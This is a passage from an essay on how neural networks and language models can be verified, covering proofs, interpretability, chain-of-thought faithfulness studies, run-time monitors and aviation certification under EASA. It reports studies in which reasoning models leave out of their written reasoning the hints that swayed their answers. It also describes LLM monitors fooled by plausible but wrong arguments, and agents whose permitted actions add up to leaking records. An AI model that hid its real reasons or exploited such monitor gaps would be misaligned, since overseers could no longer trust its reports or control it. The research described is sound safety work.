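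Specifications for language are even harder to write. In *SoK*, a review of formal methods for fact-checking, Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) divide professional fact-checking into nine stages and find that four lack a formal criterion of correctness. For example, fact-checkers and programs both routinely look for earlier checks of the same claim, but no accepted rule defines when two differently worded sentences make the same claim. A proof that a model is honest would need this rule and much else, including a way to establish what the model takes to be true.

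Engineers can get a specification wrong even when the inputs have clear meanings. One of the ten ACAS Xu requirements was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The tool found violations in 35 of 36 networks. The researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. They may well be right, but a person still had to judge the result, and the requirement as written didn't describe what the developers wanted.

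### Proofs that use an explanation

The proofs so far ignore what the network has learned. An explanation of the algorithm it learned can make a proof much shorter. In the distance network, the second neuron's total is always the negative of the first one's, so the output is |x₁ − x₂|. From this formula, we can see that the output never exceeds 1 without going through the activation patterns.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but each number added to the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64.

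In the recovered algorithm, the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can use this to cover a large group of inputs in one step, by calculating how much attention the smaller numbers could receive at most and checking whether their influence could change the answer. However, the proof has to assume that several unlikely things go wrong together, so it guarantees a lower accuracy than the model really has.

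The researchers compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the model, and explanations that matched the model more closely gave tighter guarantees. The main obstacle was the part of the weights that the explanation left out. This remainder looks like random noise and does little harm on average, but a proof has to assume its worst possible effect at each step, and these effects add up. Larger models have more steps and more of this remainder, so the problem is likely to be worse for them.

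Researchers can also use compact proofs to judge competing explanations of a network. *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2025) did this for networks that learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. A proof based on the paper's explanation ran three times faster than trying every pair, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful guarantee. An attractive but incomplete explanation can pass a few well-chosen intervention tests, but a proof based on it will guarantee very little.

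### Arguments weaker than proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, thinks strict proof is too high a standard. It wants to replace proofs with heuristic arguments, which estimate a network's average behaviour and can be corrected by later arguments. Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the idea in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). They treat two quantities as independent when nothing is known about how they are related.

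In the distance network, each neuron is on for half of all inputs. Without further information, a heuristic argument would estimate that both are on at the same time for a quarter of them. Adding the fact that the second total is the negative of the first lowers the estimate to zero, which is correct. The method can also estimate the average output without running the network. If the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each total has an average of 0 and a variance of 1/6. Treating the totals as if they followed a bell curve gives an average output of about 0.326, and the exact value is 1/3.

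ARC intends a machine to find and check these arguments, so they could be as long and complicated as the network itself. This answers the objection that no person could read a full explanation of a large model. ARC hopes to estimate the chance of a catastrophic output that is too rare to appear in tests. But an estimate can be badly wrong if the argument misses a connection, as the estimate of a quarter was. A proof that misses the same connection still gives a correct bound, though a loose one.

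Results so far are modest. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared several methods of estimating these probabilities in small transformers. Estimates based on the pattern of activations did better than plain random testing, but methods that steered the search towards dangerous inputs did better still. In January 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks, the largest with 1,408 parameters. The largest network that its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. Despite substantial effort, they couldn't fully explain a network with 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers.

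## What can be checked when nobody can read the algorithm?

If researchers can't fully explain a network with 432 parameters, they are unlikely to write down the algorithm of one with billions any time soon. But by studying a large network's decisions, people might still pick up some of what it has learned. Chess is a good test of this because programs have long played better than any human and it is easy to see whether a player has improved.

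Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people what AlphaZero knows. AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already reported that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players didn't have yet:

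1. They took positions where AlphaZero had compared several continuations and preferred one. They then searched for a weighted sum of activations that separates the preferred continuation from the rejected ones. In symbols, v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step, where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the two continuations and v holds the weights. Each v is a candidate concept.
2. They used example positions for each concept to train an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, and looked at whether it then did better on new positions of the same kind. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.
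3. They dropped another 27.1 percent of the rest, because activations from AlphaZero's own games didn't consistently describe these concepts better than activations from human games did.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the remaining concepts, three or four each. They first solved four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations but no verbal explanation. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

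| Player | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it there by a detour that provoked Black into advancing a pawn. The pawn move weakened the black king's position, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later and come out better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. After seeing the continuation, the grandmaster called the detour clever.

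*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the 2023 preprint by Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, describes its study as a proof of concept. The study had only four players and no comparison group that solved both sets of puzzles without the lesson in between. Any improvement may have come from the second set being easier, or from the first set prompting the players to look for strange moves. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The preprint also reports that players in the last phase often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

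That last definition is the main problem for verification. The players learned to find AlphaZero's moves, but the study didn't test whether they could tell when AlphaZero was wrong. The study also produced no rule that could go into a specification. The researchers describe one concept as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board".

Other fields may not have an equivalent of chess puzzles. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) reports that Mario Krenn, who studies the use of AI in physics at the University of Tübingen, expects computers to produce solutions, probably soon, that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", though he thinks other tools, perhaps AI-based ones, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. Spektrum's *KI entwirft Experimente, die kein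 Mensch mehr versteht* ("AI designs experiments that no human understands any more") describes a case that already exists, in which an AI model found a better design for gravitational-wave detectors that nobody can explain.

A physicist who doesn't understand such a design can still simulate it and calculate how sensitive it would be. That would not satisfy Krenn, who wants to understand physics from first principles, but an engineer may only need to know that the design works.

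### Reasoning in plain English

Language models seem much easier to inspect, because many of them write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Asked for 36 + 59, a model might write that 6 plus 9 is 15, that it carries the 1, and that the answer is 95. A reader can go through these lines like the rows of Turing's check sheet.

But a model that wrote those lines might not have carried a digit. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes this sum along parallel routes instead. A real trace records the machine's state after each step, whereas a chain of thought is more text from the same network and need not list what the network computed to produce it. The written steps affect the answer because the model reads them before it continues. However, it also rereads the original question at every token, so something in the question can influence the answer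 without appearing in the reasoning.

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons for an answer, but they can introduce a reason and check whether the model reports it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked models multiple-choice questions, then asked them again with a cue such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". If a model switched to D, the cue had very probably caused the switch, since answers changed for other reasons only about 1 to 5 percent of the time. Another model then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged that the cue had influenced the answer, and didn't count reasoning that only repeated the professor's opinion.

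They compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to solve problems through long chains of thought. On the professor cue, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the cue's influence 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the ordinary DeepSeek model. The three reasoning models' results depended heavily on which cue was used.

| Cue | Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek-R1 |
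|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% |
| A long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% |
| A black square that marked the right answer in earlier examples | 17% | 35% | 25% |
| An answer inserted as if the model had already given it | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

Chua and Evans suspect that training explains part of the gap between the two kinds of model. Developers of ordinary models often use a second model to score whole responses, including the reasoning. When Chua and Evans had GPT-4o score responses this way, it gave higher scores to those that did not mention the cue. DeepSeek-R1's training mostly rewarded correct final answers, regardless of the reasoning.

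Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights, using six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. Models acknowledged the hint in 39.7 percent (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of the answers it influenced. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6 percent of the final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of them.

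I would treat all these percentages as rough, because the judges disagree too.

Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that the classifiers sometimes agreed barely more often than by chance on hints that appealed to the user's opinion.

Researchers also dispute what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability? (2025)* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. If the professor's opinion made a model look harder for arguments in favour of D, and those arguments then decided the answer, the written reasoning would contain the arguments that mattered and leave out only what prompted the search. *Thought Branches (2025)* proposes investigating such cases by restarting the model many times from different sentences of its reasoning to see where the likely answer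 shifts. A sudden shift points to one bad step, while a gradual shift suggests a bias that builds up mostly without being stated.

Even if the critics are right, the omission matters to a tester, because someone who reads only the arguments for D has no reason to ask whether a different professor would have changed the answer.

### Can anyone spot the mistake?

A faithful chain of thought helps only if its reader notices the problems in it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) define reasoning as faithful if it reflects the computation behind the answer, and a behaviour as monitorable if a given monitor can detect it better than a simple baseline.

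In the first experiment, models looked for security holes in short pieces of code. A jury of three OpenAI models then graded each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury received the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. On the main model's analyses, the jury's grade matched the human grade 42 percent of the time, while grading every analysis "correct" would have matched 53 percent of the time. Across three models, the jury recognised only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

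One analysis it accepted wrongly claimed that hidden null characters (which mark the end of a piece of text in C) could make a program reserve too little memory for two copies of a text. The functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character, so the measured length always matches the length copied. Each step of the analysis sounded like something a security expert would write. Human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was difficult but feasible.

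In the second experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers a hint had changed. But a rule based only on the final answer did just as well, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning helped the monitor. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in its model GPT-6 Astra.

Other researchers check the written steps against the network's internals. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, built an attribution graph for each step that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote. They summarised each graph as a list of numbers, such as how many features were active and how densely they were connected, rather than trying to read it. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was right.

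When given a random wrong step and a random right step from the arithmetic problems, the classifier rates the wrong one as more suspicious about 92 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the best competing method. On school word problems, the figures were 70 and 63 percent. Zhao and colleagues could also correct some faulty steps by changing individual features, which suggests that the pattern in the graphs is not just a coincidence.

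This method is still far from a usable check. In one set of logic problems, only 0.2 percent of the steps were wrong. Out of 10,000 steps from that set, about 20 would be wrong, and to catch 19 of them the classifier would also flag about 7,900 correct ones. The signs of error also differed between kinds of problem, and Zhao and colleagues consider the method too computationally intensive for practical use. The classifier is itself a learned program, so a tester who relies on it has to verify it too.

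*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by tracing only a few important tokens per sentence. Its tool makes two diagrams of how the sentences relate, one based on the circuits and the other on the model's representation of the written text. The more the diagrams differ, the more likely the tool rates the reasoning to be unfaithful. It outperformed earlier detectors on four datasets. However, nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning to compare the results with. The labels in those datasets come from observable signs of unfaithfulness, so a high score shows agreement with those signs.

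### Answers that come with evidence

For some tasks, a checker can ignore the reasoning. A certifying algorithm returns its answer with a witness, and a short, readable program can use this evidence to verify the answer.

Suppose someone wants the largest number that divides both 1071 and 462. The algorithm returns 21 and, as a witness, the numbers −3 and 7. The checker does three small calculations:

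- 1071 = 51 × 21
- 462 = 22 × 21
- −3 × 1071 + 7 × 462 = 21

The first two equations show that 21 divides both numbers. The third shows that no larger number does, because any number that divides 1071 and 462 must also divide the left-hand side, which equals 21. This check works whether the answer came from a textbook method, a neural network or a lucky guess.

A "no" often needs a different kind of witness from a "yes". Imagine a network that decides whether a group of aircraft can share two altitudes without putting any two conflicting aircraft at the same one. This program checks its answers:

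```
check(answer, witness, aircraft, conflicts):
    if answer is "possible":
        for each plane in aircraft:
            if witness[plane] is neither "low" nor "high":
                return reject
        for each pair in conflicts:
            if witness gives both the same altitude:
                return reject
        return accept
    if witness is a ring of conflicts with an odd number of aircraft:
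        return accept
    return reject
```

If the answer is "possible", the witness is the list of altitudes. If it is "impossible", the witness is a ring of an odd number of aircraft in which each conflicts with the next and the last conflicts with the first. Altitudes would have to alternate around the ring, which is impossible with an odd number of aircraft.

An engineer can trace the paths through this checker or prove it correct, and the result holds for every network that supplies the answers, including one retrained the day before. The checker protects against wrong answers, but it can't guarantee that the network will find a valid witness. If the network fails to find one, the checker rejects its answer and the aircraft need another way to get their altitudes.

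With three altitudes instead of two, a "possible" answer is just as easy to check. But no known kind of short witness works for every "impossible" answer, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Many learned tasks have no witness at all. A network that finds a pedestrian in a photograph can draw a box around the person, but to confirm that the box contains a pedestrian, the checker would need the rule that nobody could write down.

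Mathematics suits this approach especially well because a proof is a witness. Many mathematicians check their proofs with Lean, a program like those that checked the seL4 and xv6 proofs. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They were written by a model it had not released, and many have proofs in Lean.

The results with Lean proofs require much less trust than the others. A mathematician still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and confirm that the proof doesn't assume anything extra, but Lean checks the proof itself, however long it is. For results without a Lean proof, somebody has to follow the whole argument, and OpenAI itself warned that these results could contain errors.

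Reading the formal statement still requires care. Lean defines division by zero as zero, so "1/0 = 0" is a theorem there, and a formal statement that involves division may be true in cases where the informal one makes no sense. A proof can also pass the check without anyone understanding it, so Krenn's complaint would still apply.

### Replacing the network with readable code

A more ambitious idea is to use the network only to discover an algorithm, then discard the network and run the algorithm as ordinary code. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud and colleagues automated this for small recurrent networks, which read their input one piece at a time and keep a short memory between pieces.

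For example, a network that adds two binary numbers by reading one digit of each at a time, starting from the right, must remember whether to carry a 1.

1. Researchers train the network, run it on many examples and record its memory after each pair of digits. The recorded activations fall into two clusters, one for "carry 0" and one for "carry 1".
2. A program replaces each cluster with a single symbol. Two digits and a carry allow eight combinations, so the network's behaviour fits in a table with eight rows.
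3. Another program searches for short formulas that reproduce the table. It finds that the digit to write is 1 if an odd number of the three inputs are 1, and that the new carry is 1 if at least two of them are.
4. The tool writes these formulas out as a few lines of Python.

A reader can compare this code with the definition of addition and prove it correct for numbers of any length. Because the code replaces the network, it no longer matters if the network fails on numbers longer than those it saw in training. Nor does anyone have to show that the code faithfully explains the network. Circuits are so hard to rely on because they need to be shown faithful in this way.

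The tool solved 32 of 62 simple tasks, and GPT-4 solved 30 when asked to write the code directly. The tool's 32 included 13 that GPT-4 couldn't solve. All the tasks had a short program to find, and the networks were tiny. Nobody has extracted readable code in this way from a large language model, and there may be no short program for recognising cats.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a much larger version of this in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). AI systems would extract what networks have learned, rewrite it as code, and prove that the code meets a specification. Computers would run only code with such a proof. People wouldn't need to trust the AI that wrote the proof, but they would still need a specification for each task.

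Since then, AI agents have become much better at writing code and proofs without extraction, as in the *Vero* tests. Extraction may therefore be worth the trouble mainly where a network has found a method that neither programmers nor their agents can come up with.

Developers can also keep the network but build it so that part of it is readable. An early design, the concept bottleneck, turns the input into scores for concepts people have named, then computes the answer from those scores alone. For a language model, no fixed list of concepts is long enough, so newer designs add a channel for everything the list leaves out.

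*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model, Steerling-8B, built by the company Guide Labs. The researchers extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained a separate model to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. In Steerling-8B, the concepts sit between the main body of the network and its output, and their contributions, plus an unnamed remainder, add up exactly to each output score. In a made-up example, a score of 3.8 for "Paris" might include 2.1 from "France", 1.4 from "capital cities" and 0.3 from the remainder. An engineer can reduce a concept's influence directly.

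The loss in performance seems moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the concept layer made models slightly less efficient to train, and this loss of efficiency didn't grow with scale. These are the developer's own results, and Steerling-8B is far smaller than the leading models.

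The exact sum also covers only the last stage. It shows that "France" contributed 2.1 to the score, but the rest of the network computed the relevance of "France" in a way that is still unreadable. If the network wrongly activates a concept, the reader can see which concept was wrong but not why.

### A simple program that watches the network

The last option is to leave the network as it is and put ordinary code around it. This code, called a run-time monitor, checks what the network does while the system is operating. If the system is about to break a rule, the monitor overrides the network or switches to a simpler fallback.

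The small collision network needs exactly this. It stays silent about the closing aircraft at 290 metres, which breaks the 300-metre requirement. A monitor fixes this in two lines:

```
monitored_alert(distance, closing_speed):
    alert = network(distance, closing_speed)
    if distance < 300 and closing_speed > 0:
        alert = on
    return alert
```

Symbolic execution works on this function even though it contains a network. The tool treats the network's output as another unknown, which may be "on" or "off", and finds two paths. When a closing aircraft is less than 300 metres away, the function takes the path that sets the alert to "on", whatever the network returned. The other path handles only aircraft that the requirement doesn't cover. The function therefore meets the requirement with any network inside it, and checking this doesn't require examining the network's weights.

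Monitors for systems that steer or brake have to act before the system breaks a safety rule. An aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second that can slow down by 2 metres per second every second needs 10² / (2 × 2) = 25 metres to stop. If the monitor and the brakes take a second to react, it needs another 10 metres. A monitor that intervenes 35 metres before an obstacle therefore prevents the collision. If it waits until 20 metres, the aircraft hits the obstacle even though the monitor detected the danger correctly. The fallback must also be safe. Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway, but an aircraft in the air can't stop and needs a different fallback.

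A monitor can only check its inputs against its rules. The monitor above has no rule against false alarms, so a network that sounded the alert for every aircraft would pass. It also doesn't check whether the distance it receives is correct. If a camera and a second network supply that distance, and the second network misses the other aircraft, the monitor has no distance to compare with 300.

Some errors never exceed the limits that a monitor checks. A monitor for TinyTaxiNet could reject an estimate of the distance from the runway's centre line if it jumps by 4 metres in a tenth of a second, because no taxiing aircraft moves sideways that fast. But if the network starts following a repaired seam in the tarmac, its estimate might drift by 2 centimetres per image. Each change is plausible, and after 200 images the estimate is 4 metres off. To detect this drift, the monitor needs another source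 of information, such as satellite positioning.

Language models that act on a computer raise the same difficulty. A short program can stop an agent from writing outside one folder or contacting an address that isn't on a list, but it can't detect whether a permitted file contains a harmful line of code. Permitted actions can also add up to a forbidden result. For example, an agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email could email the records to someone. A stricter rule could block all email after the agent has opened a record, but it would also block many harmless messages.

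Developers can use a second language model as a monitor to judge what a message means. It can catch problems that no short rule describes, but its decisions are as hard to trace as those of the model it monitors, and a plausible argument can fool it, as the null characters fooled the jury.

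## What do certifiers accept in place of a path trace?

Aircraft makers want to use neural networks before anyone can read or prove most of what the networks do. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, lists seeing in poor visibility and predicting the best flight path as problems that conventional engineering can't readily solve. Certifiers still need evidence that a neural network component is safe before they approve it.

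### Where the chain from requirement to code breaks

DO-178C depends on links between requirements, code and tests. In 2019, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on AI in aviation. Its first major report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), reviews existing standards and assesses whether they are compatible with how engineers develop machine learning.

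SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation at an FAA meeting, explains that existing standards assume people design software for other people to understand, and that source code traces to functional requirements. Complex learned models don't meet these assumptions, because people can't directly understand their design and training produces the detailed design without tracing it to those requirements.

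Each line of the small collision network's code traces to an instruction such as "multiply the inputs by the weights". A team could even write a low-level requirement that the first neuron's weight for distance is −0.9, and confirm it with a test. But the trace would stop there, because nobody could explain how −0.9 follows from the 300-metre requirement.

Code coverage doesn't help either, because a single input executes every line of a simple network. Even modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which level A requires, would add little, because the code has few decisions and almost any input exercises both outcomes of each.

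*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, describes the change to learned software as one where "data and code drive the function instead of code only".

In *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, Zietsman (2026) attributes the break in traceability largely to AI systems being non-deterministic, meaning that the same input can produce different outputs. This is true of chatbots that choose their words partly at random, but not of the collision network, which has fixed weights and gives the same answer every time, apart from rounding differences between chips. Its weights still don't trace to the requirement. Zietsman's other explanation, that training sets the weights and no requirement specifies them, fits both the chatbots and the collision network.

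### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA replaces the missing part of the chain with learning assurance. This is the planned work that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component meets its requirements at a specified level of performance and copes with new and difficult inputs. EASA and Daedalean outlined the process in 2020, and EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02) sets out the objectives in detail.

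Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. Learning assurance adds data and training in the middle, which turns the V into a W. For a camera-based network like TinyTaxiNet, the steps might look like this:

1. The team defines the operating conditions. It lists what could affect the network, such as the brightness, the rain and the blur that vibration causes in the camera, and gives a range for each. EASA calls the result the operational design domain. Experts review it for errors and gaps.
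2. The team collects and labels images that represent those conditions, and keeps a record of where each image came from and how anyone changed it. It divides the images into a training set, a validation set for comparing versions of the network, and a test set that shares no images with the other two.
3. Before training, the team writes down the network's design, the training method and the performance it expects. It then trains the network and documents the results. EASA doesn't yet accept networks that keep learning in service.
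4. The team runs the trained network on the test set, tests it against the requirements, and checks how it copes with disturbances and bad conditions.
5. The team converts the network to run on the aircraft's computer, for example by using a simpler number format. It repeats the tests on the converted network and then tests it together with the real sensors. The ordinary software rules apply to the program that runs the network, although EASA says that graphics processors will need new guidance.
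6. The team checks that the data and the tests covered everything they should have.

The record in step 2 partly replaces the link between code and requirements, since a reviewer can't trace a weight to a requirement. With the record, the reviewer can trace a training image to its source and to the operating conditions it represents.

Checking that the images represent the conditions is difficult. One method that EASA describes divides the conditions into boxes and counts the examples in each. Four conditions with ten ranges each give 10,000 boxes, and ten conditions give 10 billion. Images also vary in ways that a list of conditions can't cover, and EASA acknowledges that nobody can codify every possible background. MLEAP, a research project for EASA, found that teams have to assess completeness case by case, with several methods and usually a lot of expert judgement.

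Step 6 uses coverage again, this time of operating conditions. EASA expects the performance tests to cover all pairs of parameters. Suppose the weather can be clear, foggy or snowy, the light can be day, dusk or night, and the runway markings can be fresh or worn. That makes 18 combinations, but nine tests can include every pair of values. Those nine might leave out a foggy night with worn markings while still including fog at night, fog with worn markings, and worn markings at night. Like MC/DC, the criterion keeps the number of tests manageable but can miss a fault that appears only under a particular combination.

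### How well will it work on new inputs?

EASA requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds", limits on how much worse the network may perform in service than it did in development. One classic bound uses the number of training examples, n, and the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of examples that networks of this design could fit whatever their labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the two error rates is less than

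√((d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

For a fairly small network with a VC dimension of 10,000, trained on 100,000 images, the gap between the error rates in training and in service could be as large as 55 percentage points at 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05). A network that is wrong on 1 percent of its training images could be wrong on about 56 percent in service, so the bound is useless. Even with 10 million images, the gap could be almost 9 percentage points. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless the team has an unreasonable amount of data.

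A team can get a much tighter bound from the test set, because that bound doesn't depend on the size of the network. Hoeffding's inequality, for example, limits the gap to √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is now the number of test images. With 10,000 images, the true error rate is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, again at 95 percent confidence.

This only works if the test images are a random sample of what the network will see in service and the team hasn't used them to choose the network. If a poor result leads the team to retrain, those images have partly shaped the next version. EASA therefore warns that going back to an earlier step may invalidate the test set, and the team may need to collect a new one.

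A margin of one percentage point is still far too wide for the most critical functions. By convention, a failure that would be catastrophic for an aircraft must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing alone with 95 percent confidence, a team would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years, so testing the network alone can't provide this level of evidence. The limit applies to the whole system, however, so a backup can reduce the reliability required of the network.

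EASA sets separate objectives for stability and robustness. Stability means that small disturbances, such as sensor noise, don't change the output too much. The training process also has to be stable, so the team examines the effect of replacing some data points, introducing labelling errors or starting from different random weights. Robustness concerns adverse conditions such as fog or snow, inputs from outside the operating conditions, and adversarial examples.

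Mathematical proof could help with robustness. EASA calls formal methods promising but notes that they currently seem limited to local evaluations, such as robustness proofs for single images.

### Who needs an explanation?

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results, at the right time and level of detail. The right level of detail depends on who is asking.

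| Who | What they need explanations for |
|---|---|
| Developers | finding errors, unwanted bias and the conditions where the model performs poorly |
| Certification authorities | judging the system and overseeing it |
| Maintenance staff and safety investigators | working out what the system did before an incident or accident |
| Pilots and air traffic controllers | understanding its actions and anticipating what it will do next |

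Everyone in the table except pilots and controllers may want detailed information about the inside of the model. A pilot may have only seconds, so an attribution graph would not help. EASA's first objective here is for the manufacturer to list the people other than end users who need explanations, along with their roles and expected expertise.

EASA doesn't require anyone to recover the network's algorithm. It treats learning assurance as a precondition for explanations, because explaining a system makes little sense without confidence that it works. It also acknowledges that its process may not make the inner design of a complex model, such as a neural network, transparent enough. In that case, the manufacturer may have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways. EASA's objectives also include monitoring whether the component is still within its operating conditions, which a run-time monitor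 can do.

### Where the rules stand

Most of these rules are still guidance or proposals. EASA published Issue 02 of the concept paper in March 2024, covering systems that assist people or work with them under their oversight. On 10 November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07 (EASA, 2026). EASA presents this proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act. Its plan for the work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, uses Issue 02 as its basis.

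Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, with consultation open until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

EASA reports that certification projects already apply its first two concept papers through special conditions, so manufacturers don't have to wait for the final rules. Special conditions are requirements that a regulator writes for a product when the existing rules don't cover one of its novel features.

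SAE International and EUROCAE are also writing an industry standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026, although the first SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. The June 2026 annual report from EUROCAE (2026) still listed it as under development. In late October, the EUROCAE working group's web page, *Artificial Intelligence*, listed it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in June 2027.

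EASA will initially accept a learned component only if no part of it is at level A or B, the most critical software levels. The draft standard currently goes no higher than level C either. It covers only supervised learning, in which every training example has a label, and only networks that don't change after training.

Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown learned components to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C in a few applications, such as classifying runway signs. They consider standard verification methods insufficient above that level. As far as is publicly known, no aviation authority has certified a neural network for a function whose failure could bring down an airliner. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes uncertainty about how to certify such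 components with confidence.

### Good records and wrong logic

A team can follow every step of learning assurance and still end up with a network that has learned the wrong rule. Suppose every runway in TinyTaxiNet's data has a repaired seam along the centre line, and the network has learned to follow the seam. Nobody listed seams as an operating condition, so nobody collected images without them. The test images come from the same runways, so the network passes. The records are in order and the data cover every listed condition, but on a runway where the seam runs off to one side, the network would steer the aircraft along the seam instead of the centre line.

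In ordinary code, unlike in a learned network, a reviewer could find the line that detects a seam and ask which requirement it came from. Critics can therefore object that learning assurance provides evidence mostly about how a team built a network, and very little about the network's logic.

EASA treats a model's behaviour as inseparable from its data and learning process. On this view, checking the data is a way to check what the network could have learned. EASA's objectives also require test results, which are evidence of what the network does, regardless of how the team built it. The joint committee goes further in its presentation, equating safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and accepted levels of error.

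This answer is reasonable where the operating conditions are easy to list and the tests sample them well. It doesn't deal with the seam, which both the data and the tests left out. An explanation might have revealed it. EASA wants explanations to help developers find unwanted bias, and someone who traced the network's output back to the seam would have found such a bias. But current methods can't guarantee that a developer would find it, which is a good reason for the regulators' caution about levels A and B.

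Regulators can also do without a path trace when something else checks the network's output. EASA suggests that aviation organisations may not need to qualify an AI tool if its outputs are fully and independently verified. An AI agent that writes proofs for a proof checker seems to fit this description. A network that steers an aircraft usually doesn't, because nobody has an independent source for the right answer at every moment. Christensen and colleagues' Safety Nets are an exception because they start from a complete table of right answers.

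### Cars and language models

The comparable document for road vehicles is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It supplements the car industry's other safety standards, including ISO 26262. The manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI component, manages the data throughout the component's life, and assembles an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. As in aviation, the argument relies mainly on data, tests and a documented process. In the United States, though, carmakers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, so a regulator doesn't have to approve that argument before the car goes on sale.

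Developers of large language models have even more freedom. Neither the United States nor the European Union requires an aviation-style certificate before a language model is released, so the developer largely decides what evidence is enough. Developers publish system cards, which report a model's results in pre-release tests. Some also write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. EASA's first step would be hard to apply to a general chatbot, because nobody can list the conditions under which people will use it.

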